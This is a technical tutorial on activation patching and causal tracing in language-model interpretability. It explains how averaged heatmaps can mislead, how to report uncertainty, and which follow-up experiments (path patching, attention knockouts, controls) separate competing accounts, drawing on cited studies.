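Suppose a researcher patches MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and the restoration score peaks at layer 8 for half of the prompts and at layer 20 for the other half.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt in one half | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each prompt in the other half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
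| Average | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Every prompt has a single peak, twice as high as either of the two peaks in the average. Readers who see only the average could wrongly infer a two-stage process, such as identifying the landmark around layer 8 and finding its city around layer 20.

When prompts peak at many different layers, averaging merges the peaks into a plateau. Suppose we patch every second layer for five prompts, whose peaks fall at layers 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. Each prompt scores 0.8 at its peak, 0.4 at the neighbouring patched layers and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.24 at layer 10, 0.32 at layers 12 to 16 and 0.24 at layer 18. It looks as if layers across a broad range each contribute a little, although every prompt depends on a narrow range.

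In a residual-stream plot, averaging can make a sudden shift look gradual. If the score at the changed word drops from 1 to 0 within one layer for each of five prompts, but at a different layer each time, the average score falls in five steps of 0.2. A model that moved a fifth of the information at each of those layers on every prompt would produce the same averages.

A few prompts with large effects can also determine the pattern in the averaged heatmap. For example, if one prompt in ten has a large effect at layer 8 and the other nine have a small effect at layer 20, the average can peak at layer 8.

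| | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | Effect at layer 8 | Effect at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average effect in logits | | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Average restoration score | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The average effect is largest at layer 8, even though patching there affects only one of the ten prompts. Averaging the restoration scores instead moves the peak to layer 20, but prompts with very small gaps between their clean and corrupted outputs can also dominate that average.

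### A pattern that came from blank spaces

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a small minority of tokens produced the whole effect. The experiment disturbs groups of layers instead of patching single states, but it relies on averaging in the same way.

Researchers compared solutions to maths problems with encyclopedia text. They moved the output of each layer in either the first or the last third of the model 20% of the way towards its average value, then measured how accurately the model predicted the token three positions ahead. Their score is the extra damage to maths, relative to encyclopedia text, from disturbing the early layers, minus the extra damage from disturbing the late layers. A positive score would suggest that the early layers specialise in maths, and all five models tested had positive scores.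 For three of the models, they separated the score by the type of token the model had to predict.

| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Everything except whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2b | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.016 |

Whitespace made up only 8% to 10% of the tokens in the maths test, but excluding it reversed the sign of the result. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, whatever the correct token was. This raised their accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, which made the disturbance seem to do little harm to maths. Agreement between the models did not rule out this error, because whitespace made up a similar share of the maths text for each of them.

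### Recalled, inferred and guessed answers

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Earlier tracing studies kept the prompts that a model completed correctly and treated them all as recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tested whether this groups together prompts that have different heatmaps. They built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because models differ in what they know and which cues they follow. The table shows the four scenarios, with examples from GPT-2 XL.

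| Scenario | Example and prediction | How they selected the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | Wikipedia sentences whose next word does not start with a capital or a number |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | Little-known subject; the prediction is among the model's top three for only one wording |
| Heuristic | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | Invented subject; the prediction is among the top three for at least five wordings and matches one known cue |
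| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Well-known subject; the prediction is correct, is among the top three for at least five wordings and matches no known cue |

The known cues were an overlap between the subject and the answer, a personal name associated with a place, and a prompt that leads to the same answer when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject. Wikipedia page views in 2019 were used to judge how well known each subject was.

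Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. They traced whatever token the model predicted, since guesses can be wrong and invented people have no true citizenship. Only exact recall produced a clear peak for the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, the well-known pattern from Meng and colleagues. For generic text and guesses, the late layers at the prompt's last token had the most effect. For heuristic answers, no position stood out, although the subject's last token had more effect than it did for generic text. Results from the two Llama models supported the same conclusions.

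They then traced a mixture of 330 recalled, 340 heuristic and 330 guessed answers in GPT-2 XL. The averaged plot again peaked at the subject's last token. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the middle-layer MLPs at that token were decisive for the whole sample, but the separate traces for 67% of the sample don't support that.

The prompts with recalled answers don't need unusually large effects for this to happen. If they score 0.3 at one cell and the other prompts score 0 there, the average is about 0.1. That cell can be the brightest in the plot if the other prompts have weak or scattered effects elsewhere.

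Averaging is more misleading when prompts have unequal effects. Saynova and colleagues divided each prompt's effect by the size of its gap and limited the result to between −1 and 1. This put the prompts on a similar scale and weakened the peak at the subject. Without this step, the recalled answers dominated the plot of the mixture. Meng and colleagues averaged their effects without it.

They suggest comparing the normalised and unnormalised versions of a plot to detect mixed data. A clear difference is a good reason to look further, but it could also come from a few unstable ratios or from the limits at −1 and 1. Data can also be mixed when the two versions look alike. In the example with peaks at layers 8 and 20, normalising would not change the shape if every prompt had the same gap.

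One weakness of the 67% figure is that it assumes every guess and every heuristic answer resembles the average for its group. In another experiment, they trained a small neural network to predict the scenario from a single prompt's trace. For GPT-2 XL, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. It classified 43 of 500 heuristic and guessed answers as exact recall, and 70 of 250 recalled answers as something else. Individual traces therefore differ between scenarios, but the groups overlap more than their averages suggest.

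### What the earlier prompts contained

Meng and colleagues drew their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they built. Saynova and colleagues re-examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found 510 that the model might have answered from a cue, which was the wording in 335, a personal name in 155 and both in 20. In another check, they found 365 prompts, including 172 of the 510, whose subjects were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised. About 478 prompts, or 40%, had a well-known subject and no detected cue.

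Some of those 478 may still be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, which rules out their test for guesswork. Conversely, the presence of a cue doesn't show that the model used it. The model may know where a person with a Swedish name was born rather than infer it from the name. In 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer. Most of these had wording that suggested the answer regardless of the subject, such as a statement of religious affiliation that the model always completed with "Islam".

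Even so, Saynova and colleagues say that their mixture doesn't prove that the earlier results came from mixtures. This caution is justified because their mixture includes wrong guesses and invented people, whereas the earlier prompts were all about real subjects and had correct answers. They also regard the clear peak for exact recall as further support for the original account of factual recall. But even with a cleaner set of prompts, restoring an answer by patching a state doesn't show that the fact is stored there.

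Averages of other measurements raise the same question. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last position from reading the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In the sorted prompts, the same block cut it by 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. Saynova and colleagues infer that the 60% figure was roughly an average of recall and guesses, which would make it a poor description of either.

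Prompts within a group can still differ after sorting. The main plots used the highest-probability predictions, and a low-probability sample showed larger effects at the last token. Among the heuristic answers, prompts with suggestive wording depended more on the last token than prompts with suggestive names. Other work also suggests that individual facts differ. Hase and colleagues repeated their comparison of tracing and editing using only facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and Niu and colleagues found many factual traces without separate early and late sites.

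### What happens when tokens share a row

Prompts have different lengths, so a researcher who wants to average them has to decide which tokens correspond. Saynova and colleagues used six groups. If the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three pieces, the running example fills them like this:

| Group | Tokens in "The Colosseum is in the city of" |
|---|---|
| First subject token | First piece of "Colosseum" |
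| Middle subject tokens | Second piece of "Colosseum" |
| Last subject token | Third piece of "Colosseum" |
| First token after the subject | "is" |
| Further tokens | "in", "the", "city" |
| Last token | "of" |

This grouping can make a real effect look smaller. If patching "city" scores 0.25 and patching "in" or "the" scores 0, the row for further tokens shows their average, 0.08. The rows may also average over different sets of prompts. Only subjects with at least three tokens contribute to the middle row, and the token in a one-token subject is both first and last, so the researcher has to choose a row for it.

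In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used a fast approximation to patching to score the connections between components of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They measured two distortions caused by adding up scores across positions. Positive and negative effects can cancel, and the sum favours connections with small effects at many positions over connections with a large effect at one.

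To measure the cancellation, they ranked the connections with and without it and compared the top 1% of each list. The lists differed by 17.1%, whereas lists made with the same ranking method on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%. The same comparison for the bias towards small, widespread effects gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

One solution is to label each stretch of text by its role. "War" and "Black Plague" are both labeled as the subject, despite their different lengths. This separates the subject from the rest of the prompt, but the method still adds up the effects within each stretch, so positive and negative effects can cancel there too.

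Text that a model writes itself is harder to align, because the wording differs for every problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) gave 32 maths word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, once with an example that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and once without. For each token of the written reasoning, they copied one attention head's output at a time into the run without reasoning, just after the words "The answer is", to produce a layer-by-head heatmap. They then combined the heatmaps of tokens with the same part of speech, such as numbers or plural nouns.

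Dura and colleagues grouped tokens by part of speech because the effect of a single token depends heavily on its meaning and grammatical role, which made individual heatmaps noisy. They wanted to find heads with a consistent effect across the reasoning. Parts of speech also give problems of different lengths a common set of categories. But in "5 + 3 = 8", all three numbers get the same label, although two come from the question and one is the result. The grouping also merges tokens from the start and the end of the reasoning. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on semantic roles or arithmetic could rank the heads differently.

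The combined heatmaps did pick out heads that matter. With step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 65.6% of the problems. It solved 37.5% after the researchers disabled random heads, and none after they disabled the heads selected by one of their two measures. However, it also solved only 12.5%, or four problems, after they disabled heads selected for their response to random activations. Neither comparison tests the part-of-speech labels. The researchers could test these by shuffling them between tokens and checking whether the selected heads become less important.

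### Intervals when there are few prompt pairs

An average over a few prompts may change a lot if different prompts are chosen. In a heatmap that averages eight examples, like those by Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, one prompt with an effect of 8 logits produces an average of 1 logit even if the other seven have no effect.

Ma and Rui (2026) show how to report this uncertainty. *Where's the Plan?* tests whether models plan a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. They replaced the state at one token with the one from the other prompt and counted how often the model's second line then rhymed with the other prompt's word. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the state at the line break after layer 33 produced that rhyme in 63% of completions.

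That figure comes from 100 completions, but the researchers had only five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 completions for each. Completions for the same pair share the same words, so they are not independent evidence about rhyming in general. Ma and Rui therefore used a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw five pairs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and keep all the completions of each pair together.
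2. Calculate the average rate for the drawn pairs.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The average rate was 63%, with an interval from 48% to 78%. Treating the 100 completions as independent would give about 53% to 72%, which is too narrow. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the average isn't a good prediction for any particular couplet.

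Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because five pairs give a poor estimate of how much other pairs would vary. A standard t-interval, which accounts for the small number of pairs, would extend about 23 points on either side of the average instead of 15. The bootstrap fails when every pair gives the same result. For two smaller Gemma models, the rate at the line break was zero for all five pairs, so the reported interval runs from 0.00 to 0.00, even though other couplets could give a different rate.

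The study's main contrast holds despite this criticism. In every other model, the interval at the line break stayed at or below 21%, and in Gemma-3-27B the shift from the rhyming word to the line break was consistent across pairs. The exact layer of the peak is less certain, because the interval covers only the peak's height. Recording the peak's layer in each bootstrap sample would show how much it varies.

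The 1,322 exact-recall prompts that Saynova and colleagues collected for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, with several wordings of each, so a bootstrap for that group should resample facts rather than prompts.

A narrow interval around an average also doesn't mean that the prompts have similar scores. If 1,000 independent prompts have scores with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval extends only about 0.025 on either side of their average. The shaded band in a plot usually shows uncertainty about the average, but readers easily mistake it for the spread of the scores.

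### When averaging removes noise

Averaging is useful when a researcher wants to know how a model generally handles landmarks, not just the Louvre. A single trace reflects the particular names and wording of its prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces these effects and leaves what the prompts have in common.

Averaging is easiest to defend when the randomness is within one prompt. In causal tracing, averaging over the noise samples for one prompt gives a better estimate of that prompt's trace. Patching between two fixed prompts and scoring the logits gives the same result every time, apart from rounding, so when results differ between prompts, the model has responded to those prompts differently. Whether those differences count as noise depends on the research question.

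These differences don't necessarily come from different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. Rare and common tokens gave different circuits, but so did repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency, so the differences alone aren't evidence of specialisation. Connections found with one frequency also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

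To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did distinguish the rules. Their result is a reason for caution when comparing subgroups, but it doesn't show that averaged layer-by-position heatmaps describe individual prompts, because they didn't test for differences between token positions.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) measured how well a circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, where 1 is a full match. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A good score on pooled prompts therefore doesn't show that one mechanism handles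 them all.

They then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. They counted a failure only when the loss was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. They also sorted prompts automatically by which connections mattered and compared the groups with random ones. The sorted groups were clearly more distinct for most of the 7 pairs, but not consistently for the rest.

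The same checks work for heatmaps. To find out whether a prompt's peak is stable, a researcher can keep the clean prompt and try several replacements. Suppose the peak for the Colosseum stays between layers 7 and 9 whether the other landmark is the Louvre, Big Ben or the Kremlin, while the peaks for other clean prompts range from layer 8 to layer 20. The differences between clean prompts are then too large to be explained by the choice of replacement. If the peak for the Colosseum itself ranges from layer 8 to layer 20 across replacements, a researcher can learn little about the landmark from a single trace.

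To compare two groups of prompts, the researcher can shuffle the group labels many times and each time record the largest difference between the two averaged heatmaps in any cell. A real difference should exceed nearly all of these shuffled differences. The researcher uses the largest difference because, if each of 336 cells were tested separately at a 5% threshold, about 17 would appear significant by chance.

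### What to plot besides the average

For one token position, the researcher can plot each prompt as a row and each layer as a column, then sort the rows by the layer where they peak. The example with peaks at layers 8 and 20 would then appear as two separate blocks, and the plateau as a diagonal band. When many positions matter, the researcher can instead show complete heatmaps for a few prompts chosen at random, rather than the clearest ones.

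A histogram of each prompt's peak layer takes less space. It needs a category for prompts without a clear peak, because even a nearly flat trace has a highest point. In residual-stream plots, the layer where the score crosses 0.5 is more informative than the peak, since the score can reach 1 at the outer layers in any model.

Quantiles show how widely the scores vary in each cell. Miller and colleagues found that the known circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. But a heatmap of medians can also mislead, because the median is 0 everywhere if three prompts each have their only bright cell at a different layer.

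That result also suggests dividing the prompts by template and name order. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the same task, without patching. The circuits clustered by prompt template. They depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Separate heatmaps for each template and name order would therefore be a sensible default for this task.

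The researcher should choose such groups before looking at the traces. Sorting random traces by whether they peak early or late, and then averaging each group, always produces one early peak and one late peak. If the data suggested the groups, the researcher should test them on new prompts.

Finally, the text can state how many prompts show the same pattern as the average. For the landmark task, a report might say that the highest score at the subject's last token fell between layers 14 and 20 for 37 of 50 prompts and outside that range for 9, and that no layer scored above 0.1 for the other 4.

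## Follow-up experiments that separate one reading from another

Suppose a residual-stream heatmap for the Colosseum and Louvre prompts in GPT-2 XL is bright at "Colosseum" up to layer 20 and bright at the final token, "of", from layer 26. One attention head may copy the landmark information to the final token, or dozens may each copy a little of it. The information may move there directly or pass through "city" first. To choose between these accounts, a researcher needs an intervention whose result depends on which one is true.

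| Experiment | One reading and its expected result | The other reading and its expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Component patching | One head carries the landmark: one large effect | Many heads carry it: many small effects |
| Path patching | A head acts on the answer directly: the direct path has an effect | A later head relays its signal: only the path through that head has an effect |
| Attention knockout | "of" reads "Colosseum" in these layers: blocking that link weakens "Rome" | "of" reads "city" instead: blocking the link to "Colosseum" there changes little |
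| Patching in the other direction | The model needs the state: noising weakens "Rome" | The state is only sufficient: noising changes little |
| A second contrast | The state at "of" holds only the landmark: the model takes the rest from the new prompt | The state also holds the question or the answer: the model still says "Rome" |
| Joint patching | A dark head is idle: it stays dark after the main heads fail | The head is a backup: its effect grows |

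Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, then patching smaller components, and using path patching last. Each step reduces the number of places to test in the next.

### From a bright region to the heads behind it

In the invented heatmap, the final position brightens between layers 20 and 26, so the researcher would patch each attention head in those layers at "of", one at a time. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* patched heads individually in models that count characters. The residual-stream results showed information moving from the word and the letter to later tokens, but no single head had a strong or consistent effect. The paper concludes that the information is spread over many heads. Heads that work only in combination would also look weak when patched one at a time, so patching them as a group is a sensible next step.

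Path patching helps determine whether a head affects the answer directly or only through a later head. Suppose corrupting head A lowers the logit difference by 2. A may affect the answer only through a later head, B, or it may affect the answer directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching A's whole output can't distinguish these two structures.

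*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, separates them as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's corrupted output, but hold every other head at its clean output. Save the value that B would have computed from these inputs.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only B's value with the saved one, and measure the logit difference.

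If A works only through B, step 3 should lower the logit difference by about 2. To measure A's direct effect, the researcher uses the final residual stream in place of B. The procedure recomputes the MLPs in step 2, so an effect that counts as direct may still have passed through an MLP. To exclude those routes, the researcher also has to hold the MLPs fixed.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a simpler way to separate direct from indirect effects. In the corrupted run, the researcher subtracts the component's corrupted output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation and adds its clean output. The resulting change is the direct effect, and the rest of the ordinary patching effect is indirect. This can show that later components matter, but not which ones. For longer routes, *Localizing Model Behavior with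 Path Patching* (2023) gives each component that reads a signal its own copy of it, so that one component can receive the clean version while another receives the corrupted one.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, followed this sequence from heatmap to heads. In their task, objects are placed in boxes, the contents of two boxes are swapped, and the model has to name what one of them contains. After a residual-stream sweep, they used path patching to choose 38 of the 672 attention heads in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With all other heads replaced by their averages, the model chose the right object on 89% of 300 new examples. When random sets of 38 heads were kept instead, accuracy was 34%, which shows that the score depends on which heads remain, not just on how many.

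### Blocking a hand-over

To find which layers move information from the landmark to "of", the researcher can block attention from "of" to the landmark in a few layers at a time. Before the softmax, the researcher sets the blocked position's attention score to the most negative value available, as *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes. The head then gives that position no weight and distributes its attention over the others.

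Because the attention weights still add up to 1, a knockout increases the head's attention to other positions. Blocking different links in the same layers, or the same link in randomly chosen heads, helps show whether this side effect explains the result. A knockout also removes information about the Colosseum without supplying information about the Louvre. A perfect knockout might leave the model with no preference between "Rome" and "Paris", so the knockout's effect isn't on the same scale as a restoration score.

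### Another contrast and another state of the model

The same design works for patching in the other direction. For a second contrast, the researcher could copy the state at "of" from the Colosseum prompt into "The Louvre is in the country of". If the model outputs "Italy", the copied state supplied the landmark and the Louvre prompt supplied the question. If it outputs "Rome", the copied state held either the answer or both the landmark and the request for a city. Patching at "Colosseum" couldn't distinguish these cases, because the state there can't depend on later words.

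Removing the main heads and remeasuring the rest can reveal backup heads. Measuring the effect of removing heads together also helps distinguish backups from heads that work in sequence. Noising two heads in a chain together does less damage than the sum of noising each alone, because breaking either link already stops the signal, whereas noising two redundant heads together does more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this chain pattern in GPT-2 Small for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of the earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

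*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a case that contrasts with a backup. In 31 of its models, patching the first attention layer recovered much of the logit difference, while patching the second recovered almost none. Patching both recovered no more than patching the first alone. The second layer's small effect therefore wasn't due to the lack of a clean signal from the first, at least for the input pairs tested.

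*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another possible explanation for a growing effect. It argues that some apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads also removes this opposition, so the output falls less than expected. Weakening the main heads gradually should help distinguish counterweights from dormant backups. A counterweight's opposition should shrink from the start, whereas a dormant backup should do little until the main heads are weak.

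### Controls that could fail

The simplest control is a self-patch, which replaces a state with its own saved value. *RouteVerify* (2026) uses self-patches to check that the patching code leaves the model unchanged. Its other control replaces the difference between the two runs with a random vector of the same length.

Patching in a state from an unrelated prompt tests whether the content of the copied state matters. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of whether models can override a word's usual meaning, reports that patching states from the matching prompt gave a recovery near or above 1 in all five models. When one of the copied states came from a different item, recovery was lower for every item in every model, and the average over mismatched states was negative.

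The expected result for an unrelated donor isn't always zero. Suppose we copy the landmark's state from "The Kremlin is in the city of" into the Louvre prompt, and the model answers "Moscow". If "Rome" and "Paris" are now equally unlikely, the restoration score for this pair is 0.5, even though the donor contained nothing about Rome. A patch that damages the model can give the same score, so we also have to measure the logit of "Moscow" to tell the two cases apart.

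*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) combines two controls. One uses a donor prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the matching donor outperforms both controls.

Control positions should be positions where patching could have an effect. The first "The" in the Colosseum prompt is a poor choice, because its score must be 0 in any model. "City" is better, because it comes after the landmark and could carry information about it.

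The same concern applies to conditions in which an effect should vanish. Oh and Demberg copied only the attention weights of one group of heads between two versions of the box prompt. When the second version changed which box came first, the logit of the object at the newly selected position rose by 6.79. When it changed the objects instead, the logit of the new object, an egg, rose by only 0.26. They take the contrast as evidence that the heads select a position and don't carry the object. However, the prompt that received the weights contained no egg, and attention weights don't carry words. The second result was therefore almost guaranteed, and most of the evidence comes from the first.

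### Case one: resetting later states

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* tests whether two models that read bar charts pass information from the chart's legend to the question. Each question names a series and a category, and the legend links the series to a colour, so swapping two legend entries changes which bar gives the right answer. Patching the legend's image positions restored the original answer best in the early layers, and patching the words that name the series in the question worked in the middle layers. These results are consistent with information moving from the legend to the question, but also with the legend and the question affecting the answer by separate routes.

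The researchers therefore restored the legend in an early layer and then reset the series words to their corrupted values in a later one. If the legend's effect passes through those words, the reset should weaken it. They chose both layers using 100 questions and measured the effect on 400 others from different charts.

| States reset after restoring the legend | Restoration score, InternVL3.5-8B | Restoration score, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
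|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.967 |
| Words naming the series | 0.701 | 0.541 |
| Words naming the category | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| Target bars | 0.909 | 0.967 |
| Bars from another category | 0.910 | 0.967 |

The reset removed 23% of the legend's effect in InternVL and 44% in Qwen, which is good evidence that the series words relay some of it. The remaining effect can't be used to measure the other routes, because the series words may have passed the information on before the reset or received it again from the legend afterwards. Resetting them in every later layer would address the second possibility.

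The category words are the most useful control, since they also come from the question. The two bar controls are weaker because a legend swap leaves the bars unchanged, so there may have been little to reset.

The researchers also repeated their layer sweeps with windows of two and four layers. The scores were generally higher, but the legend's effect still faded before the effects of bar height and axis scale. Patching one layer at a time therefore doesn't explain that order.

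### Case two: knockouts and patching agree

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model that chooses between options without generating text. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token at which the model computes the option's score. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya often followed the name rather than the description. They wanted to know where the name enters the decision.

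On a sample of 320 questions, the model followed the misplaced name 66.9% of the time. Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut this rate to 16.2%. With the original names in place, the same block barely changed accuracy, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the description instead raised the rate to 86.2%, which suggests that the name and the description compete in these layers. Blocking any of six other kinds of link, in any four-layer window, changed the rate by at most 5.9 percentage points.

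They also patched states from the original questions into the ones with misplaced names. The table shows restoration scores for two sets of options that they had not used to select heads and layers.

| State patched | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Name tokens | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The effect of patching shifts from the names to the markers in the same range of layers that the knockouts identified. This agreement is valuable because the two methods have different weaknesses. The patching results alone are consistent with information from the name being relayed through the description, but blocking attention from the description to the name in all 28 layers didn't reduce the shortcut. The knockout results alone could reflect redistributed attention, but patching doesn't alter attention in that way.

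The agreement supports a range of layers rather than a single layer or head. Blocking the name in layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, less than the four-layer window did, and disabling any one head lowered it by at most 8.8 points. How much attention a head paid to the name also did not predict its effect (rank correlation of 0.01 across 448 heads).

Khan and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. They expected the model to read names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking the link there changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. They used only synthetic questions and tested only versions of Laya, so other models may read names elsewhere.

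### Case three: thresholds set in advance

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement. For example, someone asking whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash should drive, because the car has to be there. They copied the final token's state from a prompt that states the requirement into one that leaves it implicit, and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong answer.

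A patch that simply pushed the model towards one answer would also raise this measure, so they patched the same state into versions of the questions where the requirement no longer applied. Before running the test, they defined success as a gain above 1 nat where the requirement applied and a change of at most 1 nat where it didn't. A gain of 1 nat, the unit of natural logarithms, multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

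| Model | Change when the requirement applies | Change when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +6.38 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.07 | +0.03 |

Qwen3-14B passed on 100 scenarios, and the large difference between its two results is evidence against a general push. But the second result was close to the limit. The model's preference fell by about half, from 1.66 to 0.82 nats, so the paper's description of those questions as unchanged is too generous. Setting thresholds in advance prevents researchers from changing the standard after seeing the result, but readers still need the raw values.

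A classifier could tell from GPT-OSS-20B's states, with 88% accuracy, whether the requirement applied, but the patch had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the requirement without using it, though they note that patching several layers might succeed. Their conclusion is too strong for a patch at one position in one layer, because later layers could have read the original prompt again.

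The paper also mentions a control that shuffles donors between scenarios but gives no results for it. Those results would show whether Qwen needs the requirement from the matching scenario or responds to any prompt that states one.

### Four claims about one heatmap

These claims about the invented GPT-2 XL heatmap run from weakest to strongest. Suppose the score at "Colosseum" after layer 15 is 0.9.

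1. "For this pair, copying the state at 'Colosseum' after layer 15 moves the logit difference 90% of the way to its clean value." The sweep is enough for this, once the researcher has run a self-patch and checked the cells whose scores the architecture fixes.

2. "Up to about layer 20, the state at a landmark's name tells later layers which landmark the prompt is about." This needs many landmarks, with the spread across individual prompts. Donors such as the Kremlin should produce their own cities, and random vectors of the same length should not. The researcher should also report the logits of the two answers separately.

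3. "Attention in layers 21 to 26 carries the landmark straight to the last token, and the model depends on that link." The researcher has to block the link on clean prompts and compare the result with blocking other links in the same layers. To rule out a relay through "city", they can restore "Colosseum" and hold "city" at its corrupted values in every later layer, which should barely lower the score. Naming particular heads would also require component patching and path patching.

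4. "These twelve heads are how GPT-2 XL carries a landmark to the end of the sentence." The researcher has to noise all the other heads together, on prompts with varied landmarks and wording, and show that the answers survive. Random sets of twelve heads should do much worse. Corrupting the twelve should then break the behaviour. If it doesn't, the search for backups begins, and the claim has to include them or become narrower.

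None of these experiments would support the claim that the model stores the fact in those heads, because they all leave the weights unchanged.

### Costs and open questions

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each. For one pair of prompts, the main experiments would need roughly the following number of runs, not counting the clean and corrupted runs.

| Experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Residual-stream sweep over seven tokens | 336 |
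| Each head in layers 21 to 26, patched at "of" | 150 |
| One link blocked in every four-layer window | 45 |
| Paths between twelve chosen heads | Up to 132 |
| Search for backups among the other 1,188 heads | 2,378 |

The last figure uses Gong and colleagues' method, which needs two shared runs plus two more for each candidate. With 50 prompt pairs, the backup search takes about 119,000 runs. Testing every head-to-head path in the model would take about 1.4 million runs for a single prompt pair, so researchers narrow the search first. Gradient-based approximations reduce the computation needed for screening, but they can miss dormant backups.

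Even a complete set of these tests may describe only one of several routes to the answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* examines prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers passed Merkel's representation through a few chosen layers and used the states of another person, such as Bill Gates, in the layers they skipped. They searched for sets of layers that still produced "German" but stopped doing so if any layer was removed from the set.

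In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these sets usually contained several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, deeper and longer than the first. If the same is true of the Colosseum fact in GPT-2 XL, showing that one group of layers is enough to produce "Rome" would not rule out another way of producing it.
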